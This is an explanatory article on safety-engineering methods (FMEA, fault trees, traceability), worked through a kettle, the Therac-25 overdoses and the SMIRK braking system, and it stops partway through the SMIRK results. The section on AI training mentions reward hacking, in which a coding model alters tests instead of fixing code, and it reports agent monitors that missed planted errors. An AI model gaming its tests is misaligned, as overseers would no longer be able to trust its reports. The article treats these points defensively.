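# Hazard analysis and failure tracing for frontier AI: from observed failures to design and training requirements

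## Hazards, failure modes, fault trees and hazard logs

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering concerned with how a system could hurt someone and what its makers should change to prevent it. Engineers use failure tracing after something has gone wrong, to work back to the causes. Aviation, car making, medicine and nuclear power share a small set of methods for both. The best-known methods date from the 1940s to the 1960s, when the equipment consisted of relays, valves and pumps.

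AI developers have begun to borrow these methods, though the fit isn't obvious. A large AI model learns its behaviour from data, so no engineer wrote the rule behind any particular answer, and there is usually no broken part to remove and inspect. Developers can still name the danger, find its causes, and then turn each cause into a condition that someone can test. This sequence is easiest to see in a machine with few parts, such as an electric kettle.

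### Harm, hazard, fault and failure

A typical kettle has two safeguards. When the water boils, steam reaches a small switch, which cuts the power. If that switch does nothing and the water boils away, the heating element overheats and a second switch, the dry-boil cutout, cuts the power.

Harm is the injury or damage, such as a burnt hand or a kitchen fire. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. One hazard of a kettle is a heating element that is switched on with no water over it. Usually someone smells hot plastic and unplugs the kettle before any harm occurs. Engineers still list the hazard because they can't control whether anyone is in the kitchen, so they need to make the element less likely to stay on.

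A part fails when it doesn't do its job on demand, as when a kettle's cutout gets hot and should open but stays closed. "Fault" is a wider term that includes every failure and many events that aren't failures. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA, explains the difference using a relay, an electrically operated switch. A relay that receives its voltage and doesn't close has failed. If it closes at the wrong moment because of a problem upstream, the relay has worked properly, but the circuit is in a bad state, which the handbook calls a fault. It gives the same label to a drawbridge attendant raising one leaf at the wrong time. A timer plug that switches on an empty kettle at seven in the morning would also be a fault, even though every part works. In software, this sort of fault tends to matter more than breakage,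 which is why STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), one of the newer methods, looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback.

A failure mode is a specific way a part, function or step can fail to do what it should. The cutout has at least two failure modes. It can stay closed when it should open, which may start a fire, or open when it should stay closed, which stops the water from heating. The second is a nuisance but safe, and an analysis that recorded only "cutout fails" would not distinguish it from the first.

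Whether something counts as a mode, a cause or an effect depends on the level of the system being analysed. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate this with a doorbell. For the designer of the whole doorbell, "fails to ring when someone pushes the button" is the failure mode, and a switch that doesn't make contact is the mechanism. For whoever procures the switch, not making contact is the mode. For the switch's designer, it is an effect, and the modes are things like broken contacts. Similarly, when a hospital's software includes an AI model, a wrong answer from the model is a cause to the hospital and an effect to the people who trained the model. Two teams that start at different levels can therefore produce tables that don't match, even if both fill them in in good faith.

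### Where the methods came from

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) began as a US military procedure. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates the idea to 1949 and says it has changed little since. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. Boeing, in its guide to fault trees, credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with conceiving the technique in 1962. Boeing then applied it to the Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missile, where analysts had to study events including an inadvertent launch.

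Adoption was uneven. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, someone at NASA calculated the chance of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home early in the Apollo programme. The result was so low that the agency became reluctant to use such estimates and relied on FMEA and other non-numerical methods until the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry began using probabilistic methods sooner, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the US nuclear regulator published its own fault tree manual in 1981.

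### One row of an FMEA

An FMEA is a bottom-up table of failure modes with their effects, causes, detection and remedies. A team goes through the system part by part (or step by step, for a process), asks what would happen if each part failed in a particular way, and records each answer as a row. The table below shows two such rows as columns; the kettle and its scores are invented.

| Column | Cutout sticks | Kettle clicks off early |
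| --- | --- | --- |
| Part | Dry-boil cutout | Steam switch |
| Function | Cut the power when the element overheats | Cut the power when the water boils |
| Failure mode | Contacts stay closed | Contacts open too soon |
| Effect | Element stays live in a dry kettle; possible fire | Lukewarm water |
| Cause | Contacts too small for the current weld together | Weak spring |
| Present checks | Test of one kettle per batch | Test of one kettle per batch |
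| Severity (1–10) | 9 | 5 |
| Occurrence (1–10) | 3 | 6 |
| Detection (1–10) | 7 | 6 |
| Risk priority number | 189 | 180 |

Severity rates the effect. The team gives the fire a 9 and keeps 10 for dangers that arrive without warning. Occurrence rates how often the cause arises, from practically never to very often. Detection is the confusing score because its scale runs backwards, so a high score means that the present checks will probably miss the problem. Teams take all three scores from printed tables that describe each rank.

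Older versions of the method used estimated probabilities instead of ranks, and an example from one of them shows why the "failure mode" column is useful. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the nuclear regulator's manual, considers two amplifiers in parallel, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Either can carry the signal alone. If the system goes down only when both fail, and the failures are independent, the chance is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But 90% of failures leave an amplifier "open", which is harmless while the other one works. Another 5% are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier brings down the whole system. The handbook cautiously treats the last 5%, a mixture of 28 other modes, as equally bad. Each amplifier therefore has two kinds of failure that can bring down the system, each with a probability of 0.00005. Across both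 amplifiers these add up to two in ten thousand, 200 times the estimate that ignored failure modes.

Textbooks on FMEA describe its limits. It examines failures one at a time, so it reveals little about two modest failures that do damage only together. Vesely and colleagues also warn that a team can start filling in forms and mistake that for analysis, and they think it foolhardy for one person to attempt an FMEA of a complex system alone.

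### The trouble with multiplying ranks

A real FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, and nobody has the time or money to act on all of them. For decades, teams usually chose by risk priority number (RPN), which is severity × occurrence × detection and ranges from 1 to 1,000. In the table, the sticking cutout scores 9 × 3 × 7 = 189 and the early click-off scores 5 × 6 × 6 = 180. The scores are nearly equal, even though the first failure could cause a house fire and the second results in lukewarm tea.

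Part of the trouble is that the risk priority number (RPN) weights severity, occurrence and detection equally. Barsalou gives an example of two failures that both score 120. One, with severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2, is a threat to life with a good check in place. The other, with severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10, is something customers would barely notice. Quality Digest (2020) gives a similar pair at 240, but notes in the old method's defence that teams already had instructions to attend to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the RPN.

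The other objection is that the RPN multiplies scores that are only ranks, and a special rule for high severities doesn't fix this. Severity 8 is worse than severity 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet multiplication treats it as if it were. Multiplying the scores also means that a small disagreement can change the order of priorities. If one engineer scores detection for the early click-off at 7 instead of 6, its RPN rises from 180 to 210 and it ranks above the fire.

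In 2019 the US and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that dropped the RPN, the product of the three scores. They also had a practical motive. According to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from VDA's quality centre, VDA QMC, suppliers to both European and North American manufacturers had to score the same risks on two different sets of tables. AIAG (2019) announced the RPN's replacement, Action Priority, with the handbook. The team still scores severity, occurrence and detection, but then looks up the combination in a table that gives a priority of High, Medium or Low. Severity counts most in that table, occurrence next and detection least. As Barsalou reads it, a severity of 9, an occurrence of 3 and a detection of 7 give High. Of his two rows with an RPN of 120, the threat to life is rated High and the unnoticeable defect Low.

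The rating sets the priority for action and does not measure the risk itself. If it is High, the team must make an improvement or give a strong written justification of why the present controls are enough. If it is Medium, the team should do one or the other. A Low rating requires no action.

It is less clear how much this changes in practice. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and compared the new ratings with a common rule of thumb, acting on every RPN of 100 or more. Teams that acted on High and Medium ratings would have about as many improvements to make as before, while teams that acted only on High would have fewer. A real product's failures may be distributed differently from the simulated scores. Still, the benefit seems to come more from which problems get attention than from how many. The new tables also rest on a committee's judgement, but anyone can look up the weighting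 and argue with it. A 2021 standard from SAE, the engineering society, lets teams use either the RPN or the new ratings.

### A fault tree with three causes

A fault tree is a top-down diagram that breaks one unwanted event, called the top event, into the combinations of causes that produce it. The causes are joined mainly by AND gates and OR gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if every cause below the gate occurs, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one does.

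Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to think "myopically", one small step at a time. Analysts who jump straight to a favourite explanation can miss other causes. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either a blockage in the tap or a lack of water reaching it. The analyst then moves to the next thing up the pipe, and considers whether the water company has shut off the supply only later.

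For the kettle, let the top event be that the element stays live after a full kettle has boiled dry. One step back there are two possibilities. Both switches sat in the circuit and neither opened, or the current found a way round them. That gives three basic causes, with probabilities per boil that are far too high for any kettle on sale but keep the sums short:

- A: the steam switch fails to open (0.01)
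- B: the dry-boil cutout fails to open (0.02)
- C: a wiring fault feeds the element past both switches (0.0001)

The top event is (A AND B) OR C. If the causes are independent, the AND gate multiplies the probabilities of A and B, giving 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The OR gate adds the probability of C and subtracts the probability that both branches happen at once, giving 0.0002 + 0.0001 − 0.00000002, or about 0.0003 (three boils in ten thousand). A and B would not be independent if both switches could fail because their contacts came from the same bad batch, which is an example of a common-cause failure.

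A cut set is any set of basic causes that is sufficient for the top event if they all occur. It is minimal if removing any cause would leave a set that is no longer sufficient. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {A, B} and {C}. {A, C} is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because C alone is sufficient.

C is a hundred times less likely than A, yet it accounts for a third of the total because it has no backup. The tree shows that either halving the failure rate of the steam switch or eliminating C would reduce the total to 0.0002, so a designer can ask which is cheaper. An FMEA would have identified C, since C is a single failure, but it would have rated A on its own as mild because the cutout takes over, and it might have rated B as mild too.

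The answer also depends heavily on what the analyst assumed at the start. In the example of the timer plug and the empty kettle, there is no water to make steam, so the steam switch cannot act. A is now certain, and the total rises to about 0.02, nearly seventy times the earlier figure, even though every component is as reliable as before. Vesely and colleagues make a similar point about what an analysis leaves out. In their example, a system's hardware has a one-in-a-million chance of being down in a given month, and staff switch the system off for a five-minute check each month. The check alone makes the system unavailable about one ten-thousandth of the time, a hundred times more than the hardware does.

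A fault tree covers only its own top event, which somebody has to think of first. An FMEA covers a wider range of failures but misses combinations of them. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore recommend working both backward from the top event and forward from individual failures.

### Hazard logs and traces

Analyses like these go out of date as soon as the design changes or the people who did them leave. To preserve the knowledge through these changes, teams keep a hazard log, an up-to-date record of each known hazard with its causes, controls, remaining risk, owner and evidence.

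Traceability makes the record useful. It means that recorded links connect a failure or hazard to its causes, requirements, changes and tests, and that readers can follow them in either direction. A safety requirement here is a testable condition on a design, dataset, training process or operation that prevents or limits a hazard.

| Link | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Failure | Returned kettle with a scorched base; cutout contacts welded shut |
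| Hazard | Element stays live with no water over it |
| Cause | Contacts made for 10 amps carry 13 |
| Requirement | Cutout opens within 10 seconds of boiling dry, after 10,000 uses at 13 amps |
| Change | Contacts made for 16 amps |
| Test | 50 cutouts, each used 10,000 times at 13 amps; all 50 open in time |

A customer or a court can read the trace downwards to see what the manufacturer did about the scorched kettle. Reading it upwards helps stop the fix from being undone. Suppose that two years later a buyer for the manufacturer finds a cheaper 10-amp contact and wants to know why the design uses such an expensive one. The buyer can follow the design change back to the requirement, the cause, the hazard and finally the returned kettle. The trace also shows gaps. A hazard with no test at the end of its chain is still open, even if someone says it is closed, and the company may be able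 to drop a requirement that leads back to no hazard.

Organisations tend to skimp on the last link. In the AIAG and VDA procedure, as VDA QMC describes it, each action has a responsible person and a deadline, and the team must confirm that the action was effective before it writes up the results. Testing fifty cutouts without a failure is not conclusive, because a batch with a true failure rate of 5% would pass that test about one time in thirteen. To be 95% sure that the rate is below the 2% assumed in the fault tree, the manufacturer would need to test roughly 150 cutouts without a failure.

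### Where a requirement can act on an AI model

The kettle maker's requirement applied to a metal contact. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has no such part, but its developer can set conditions and check them at several points during development.

Development starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Most of what the model can do comes from this stage. Requirements for pretraining specify what the document collection must include and exclude. For example, a requirement might be that a filter for instructions on making chemical weapons miss fewer than 1% of the pages containing them in a labelled sample, since the whole collection is too large for people to read.

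A pretrained model continues text but is not very good at answering questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. A requirement for fine-tuning can specify situations that the examples must cover. If a model gives out drug doses without asking the patient's weight, the developer might require several hundred examples in which the right reply is to ask for it, followed by a test on new cases.

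In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions and receives a score for each, called the reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may come from human ratings, from a second model trained to predict such ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Each of these is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants, and where the two differ, training reinforces whatever scores well. For example, a coding model may learn to alter the tests instead of repairing the code. This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. A requirement can address the scoring (the tests must be stored where the model cannot write to them) or its supervision (people must read a fixed number of the highest-scoring runs every week).

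Other controls don't change the model's weights. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer, or a company using the model, places before the user's messages. Changing it takes minutes, so it is tempting to use for quick fixes. But the model may not follow it every time, so a requirement that the prompt contain a certain sentence is worth little without a test of how the model then behaves.

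Tools and permissions are closer to the kettle's cutout. An AI agent is a model that can use tools to take actions such as searching the web, running programs or sending email. Permissions determine what those tools can reach, and ordinary software enforces them. If an agent can draft a payment but only a person can release it, that limit holds whatever text the model produces, as long as the surrounding software has no flaw that lets the agent bypass it.

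A model must pass release tests before anyone outside the developer can use it. These tests work best when the developer sets the pass mark before seeing the results. As with cutouts, a few hundred runs without a failure cannot show that the failure happens less than once in a million conversations.

Monitoring covers what happens after that, through automatic checks on the model's inputs and outputs and through people who review what the checks flag. The checks soon flag more than people can review, just as an FMEA can produce more rows than its team can handle. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tried an FMEA-style answer on an early-stage agent system that carried out an audit procedure on invented documents. It sorted findings into four severity levels adapted from a US military safety standard. Over 220 runs, fixed rules sent 10,210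 findings of marginal severity to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to human investigators, which greatly reduced the number people had to review in this one synthetic test. However, the monitors could not tell documents with deliberately planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's stages fitted together hid the effects of those errors. The short list that reached the investigators was therefore no evidence that the system had handled the documents correctly.

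## Therac-25: a fault tree that left out software errors

Every basic cause in the kettle's fault tree was a hardware fault, but the safety of the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation, depended mostly on software. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, drew up a fault tree for the machine in March 1983. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients.

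*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the case from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the account has gaps, especially about how AECL developed and managed its software.

### What the machine had to get right

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which magnets swept back and forth to spread it to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much of the X-ray beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current.

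The scanning magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable, which rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. A third position held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was never meant to be on in that position. The main hazard was an X-ray-strength beam with no target or filter in its path.

Older accelerators guarded against this with interlocks, devices that physically keep the beam off unless the equipment is in place. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the scanning. It could work without its computer, which was added for convenience. On the Therac-25, the computer positioned the turntable and checked its position, and AECL decided not to duplicate all the old hardware protection. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing routines from earlier models.

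### The 1983 fault tree

AECL's analysts listed three assumptions. The first was that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining errors out of the analysis. The second was that software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying. The third was that computer errors come only from faulty components or random interference, such as electromagnetic noise.

AECL's fault tree did include computer failures. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, but AECL's report justified neither number. Based on the report's assumptions, Leveson and Turner think the numbers covered only hardware failures inside the computer. They don't say whether the figures are per hour or per treatment. If they are per hour, the eleven Therac-25s ever installed, running day and night, would together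 select the wrong mode about once in 2,600 years.

An event under an OR gate with an assigned probability of 10⁻¹¹ adds almost nothing to the probability of the top event, so anyone using the tree to decide what to improve would have ranked the computer last.

The assumption about wear is true, but it doesn't support numbers like these. Parts that wear out fail at different times in different machines, so engineers can estimate a failure rate from past failures and replace parts before they are due to fail. A design fault in software is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Until then, the program looks reliable. The hospital in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident. A second computer running the same program would not have helped, because the same fault could have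 made both fail (a common-cause failure).

The software had also been tested less thoroughly than AECL claimed. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that it had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use, which tests only the sequences that operators happen to type.

### The microswitch diagnosis

The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The hospital's physicist later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A typical treatment dose is about 200 rads. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not.

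In July the machine stopped five seconds into treating a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the "P" key to proceed, which was normal practice because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. It kept stopping in the same way and shut down after the fifth pause. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected a brief failure in one of three microswitches that reported the turntable's position to the computer. When its engineers wired in the suspected failure, they found that one broken line could make the position ambiguous. They changed the design so that the computer could still determine the position if any one switch failed, and added a software check that the turntable was moving.

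AECL then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000), yet it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect the cause. Leveson and Turner think AECL may have reached this figure by combining a microswitch's typical failure probability, about 10⁻⁵, with those of the other interlocks through an AND gate. Such a calculation would not account for an overdose with some other cause.

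The claim also made the next accident harder to recognise. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, received the modified switches in September 1985, and in December a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. Staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the improvement AECL had claimed kept them from suspecting the machine. AECL sent the hospital two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, and said there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff attributed the burn to "cause unknown".

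Others proposed better safeguards at the time. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, a sensor that would check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock and wanted dose malfunctions to end the treatment instead of pausing it. None of these measures required knowing why the turntable had been in the wrong place. AECL installed no independent interlock at that stage and only reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

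### Fast typing

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray out of habit when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, returned to the bottom of the screen and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the one she had requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed. Later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

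AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message, and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the hospital put it back into use. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got the same message. Both patients died of their overdoses.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. They found that it depended on how fast the operator typed. An AECL engineer who tried to reproduce it the next day failed until Hager told him how fast to type.

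The fault was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on the order in which the program's simultaneous tasks finished. After the operator entered a mode and energy, one task used them to position the turntable while another looked up the beam settings and set a series of magnets. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds. The magnet routine checked for edits only while a flag was on, and the program cleared that flag after the first of several delays. The routine therefore missed the edit when an operator changed "x" (X-ray) to "e" (electron) and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds. The screen showed the correct prescription and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. No other part of the program compared the turntable position with the beam settings.

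The dose reading was low for a separate reason, which was that the beam was concentrated enough to saturate the chambers measuring it, and saturated chambers read low. The operator's screen therefore showed an underdose when the patient had received perhaps a hundred times the prescribed amount.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his Therac-20 tripped fuses and breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to practise on it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the unusual ways the students edited the screen. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the error had only been a nuisance for years. On the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits, it killed two people. The older machine's good record was therefore poor evidence that the reused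 code was safe, because the hardware had masked the code's failures.

### A counter that returned to zero

The last overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, came from a different fault. The operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient, then gave the "set" command to return it for treatment.

While the machine was getting ready, the program ran a test routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a variable, and the program checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte of memory, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the command when the variable was at zero, and the beam came on at full energy with no target in place and no scanning.

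The patient, who died in April, had been prescribed a total of 86 rads. AECL's preliminary measurements suggested that he had received 8,000 to 10,000 rads over two attempts. His burn was striped, like that of the patient in December 1985.

An FDA official thought the Hamilton accident had probably happened the same way. Leveson and Turner also think software was the more likely cause there, although nobody can now establish which error was responsible. If they are right, AECL had fixed a real weakness that had not caused the injury. In any case, four of the six overdoses came after the microswitch fix, because the hazard had other causes.

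### From patches to interlocks

AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents with a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. The agency declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan, which went through five revisions.

After the January 1987 accident, an FDA director wrote that the existing plan could reasonably be expected to correct the Tyler faults, but that he was not confident about the safety of the whole system. The agency now required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL advised hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine from February to August 1987, at the request of the US and Canadian regulators.

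The main changes differed in how much they relied on the program being right:

| Change | Danger it addresses | Protects if the program is wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the editing routine | The Tyler fault | No |
| Give the counter a fixed value other than zero | The January 1987 Yakima fault | No |
| Suspend treatment after any dose-measurement fault | Repeating an overdose by pressing "P" | Only partly |
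| Hardware circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse | An excessive beam, whatever the cause | Yes |
| Hardware turntable interlock | Beam on with the turntable out of position | Yes |
| Potentiometer with a visible reading | Turntable out of position without the operator knowing | Yes, if the operator looks |

Each software correction addresses one known cause, while the hardware circuits address the hazard itself and so also cover causes that nobody has found yet. Some evidence for this comes from AECL's quality assurance manager. According to an FDA report, he said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the January 1987 overdose, even though AECL had drawn them up before it knew about the counter. But no hospital had received the changes by then, nine months after the second Tyler accident.

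Safety systems can again lose the independence that hardware backups provide. In *The Therac-25* (2017), a look back at the case, Leveson wrote that where industries still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### How good was the evidence for the fix?

An FDA reviewer found that AECL's test data on the editing correction showed the opposite of what the company claimed: edits had no effect on the beam. AECL's quality assurance manager replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly and that he himself had seen the machine work properly, and he promised to repeat the test. When users asked for the source code and an independent evaluation of the software, he refused to provide the code and said an independent evaluation "might not be possible".

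However, the FDA made its approval depend on a new safety analysis, which AECL finished in November 1988. This time the fault trees included software failures, at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the 1983 figure for selecting the wrong energy was also per hour, the new rate was ten million times higher. AECL based the new rate on the software's record in use, but applied it to every kind of software failure. Leveson and Turner compare this to giving every possible failure of a car the same probability. They still think the trees were useful for showing which combinations of failures led to an overdose.

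AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The inspection found no path that led to a wrong result in beam scanning or energy selection, but the code was so complex that AECL did not have much confidence in its reliability. AECL therefore decided to add interlocks, independent of the computer, for both functions. These were among ten further hardware changes due by mid-1989. The FDA's Ed Miller had written in 1987 that he could not be certain all the dangerous software errors had been found, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results from any that remained.

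## A pedestrian-braking system: from a road hazard to training-data requirements

An interlock could protect Therac-25 patients because engineers knew exactly where the turntable had to be. A car that brakes for pedestrians has to recognise people in camera images, and no programmer can write rules that cover every pose and type of clothing. Developers instead train a neural network on labelled images, so the safety requirements have to cover the training images as well as the car.

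SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that Swedish companies and the research institute RISE built as a demonstration. Its network is tiny by current standards, but its whole trace is public, which is rare. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues set out the hazards, requirements and test results. They also released the code and 185 gigabytes of images. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the terms of RISE's *SMIRK* code repository prohibit use in real vehicles.

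### Two hazards and one requirement

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary software calculates how soon the car would hit them. If that time is under four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to the detector, a network that draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. If the detector finds one and the detection passes some further checks, the car brakes at full force.

Someone could get hurt even if no part of the braking system breaks. The car industry's main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. Its companion, ISO 21448, also covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough. For example, a working camera and a bug-free program might fail to recognise someone carrying a ladder. SMIRK's developers followed an earlier version of ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) published in full while their work was under way, and assumed that everything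 ISO 26262 requires was in place.

They also defined an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which the system has to work. SMIRK's ODD is a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The developers kept the domain small so they could produce a complete safety case.

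A workshop then identified two hazards. The car might fail to detect a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for no reason, which the team called ghost braking and rated as slightly less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

One system safety requirement covers both failing to brake for a pedestrian and ghost braking. SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into two requirements for the machine-learning component. The "if" became a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds, and the "only if" became a requirement to reject objects that don't resemble the training data. The two are in tension because a car could avoid ghost braking by never braking, or avoid missing any pedestrian by always braking.

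### Putting numbers on the detector

The team then wrote six performance requirements for objects on a collision course:

- Within 80 metres, the detector identifies pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%.
- Within 50 metres, it misses no more than 7%.
- Within 80 metres, it produces false positives at a rate of no more than 0.1% per image.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
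- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It processes at least ten images a second.

The requirement on sequences is needed because an average may not reveal a dangerous run of consecutive misses. At 70 km/h the car travels almost two metres between images, so a single miss matters little, but five in a row reduce the distance left for braking by nearly ten metres.

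Four further requirements deal with robustness. The detector must find pedestrians throughout the ODD, in any upright pose and of any size or appearance. Reviewers added the size and appearance requirements when they inspected the draft. None of the requirements cover people sitting or lying on the road.

The team took the 93% from a worked example in the guidance it was following, and most of the other limits from earlier research. It checked that the 93% was achievable, but did not calculate the limits from an acceptable number of injuries. Meeting the limits is therefore weak evidence about how many people a real car would hit.

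### AMLAS, stage by stage

That guidance is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), combines a six-stage development process with templates for the safety argument, so that a team collects its evidence as it builds.

| Stage | What the team must do | What SMIRK's team did |
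| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Decide which system safety requirements fall to the learned part, and in what setting | Gave both hazards to the pedestrian recogniser, within the ODD |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn them into conditions on the model | Wrote the performance and robustness requirements and had reviewers inspect them |
| 3. Data | Derive requirements on the data, then produce separate sets for development, internal tests and verification | Wrote 20 data requirements and simulated 5,028 scenarios |
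| 4. Learning | Train the model and check it on the internal test data | Trained a standard detector, YOLOv5s |
| 5. Verification | Test on data that had no influence on training | Gave the job to engineers who had not worked on the model |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the whole system and test that | Ran 38 driving scenarios and logged known errors |

A team may repeat the process several times, because it can have to return to the data or the requirements when a test fails. By the end it has 34 documents, datasets and other pieces of evidence for a scenario with one pedestrian on an empty road.

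### Requirements on the pictures

The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. To be relevant, each picture must show a road in the operational design domain from the car's own viewpoint, which excludes pictures of heavy snow. To be complete, the set must include pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, at every speed from standing still to running, from all angles and partly hidden. To be balanced, it must represent pedestrians of different genders and ages, and include pictures with and without pedestrians. To be accurate, the box around each pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

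Borg and colleagues adapted most of these requirements from an earlier project, but deleted the word "sufficient" from the completeness requirements to make them more specific. A reviewer can check whether the data set contains pedestrians at 90 metres, but would need to use their own judgement to decide which distances are "sufficient".

A matrix links each detector requirement to the data requirements that support it. For example, the requirements for a range of distances and for tight boxes support the 50-centimetre limit on position, since a network that learns from loose boxes will probably draw loose boxes. The matrix also shows that no data requirement supports the limit on repeated misses. It has no column for the requirement to include examples without pedestrians, which the team had added mainly to match the earlier project and anticipate assessors' questions.

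The simulator had eight human figures, and the team ran each one through 616 scenarios that varied speed, direction and distance. Five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, served as objects that should not trigger the brakes. Because the pictures were so alike, the team split them by figure rather than at random. The team trained the detector on two men, one woman and a cylinder. A child, a construction worker and a businesswoman appeared only in the verification data, along with cubes and pyramids.

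This made the final test harder and more informative. It also meant that the training data contained no children, although the full dataset included every type of pedestrian in the ODD.

### The safety cage

A detector assigns a confidence score to each box, and developers set the minimum score for a box to count as a detection. SMIRK's team chose a threshold that kept false positives to 0.1% on its development data, which met the limit. The internal test data had cones and spheres, which were new to the detector, instead of cylinders, and the false positive rate rose to 0.42%, above the limit.

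No training set can contain every object that might turn up on a road. The team therefore added a "safety cage", whose main part is an out-of-distribution detector, a check for inputs unlike the training data. The detector uses a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses a picture to about 3% of its size and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder learned only from the training pictures, it should rebuild similar ones well and strange ones badly. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, the cage rejects the object and the car doesn't brake for it. Hand-written rules add simple checks, such as that a pedestrian can't be in mid-air.

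Comparing whole images failed because the background obscured the differences between a person and a cone, so the team cropped each image to the detected object. The cage was still unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for anything nearer than 10 metres.

The cage protects only against ghost braking, and it can worsen the other hazard, failing to brake for a pedestrian. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object, so one bad image can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. The detector and the cage also learned from the same images, which creates a risk of common-cause failure. If someone looks unlike anyone in those images, the detector may be less likely to find that person and the cage may be more likely to reject them.

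### Which requirements SMIRK met

The independent engineers tested the model on 208,884 verification images.

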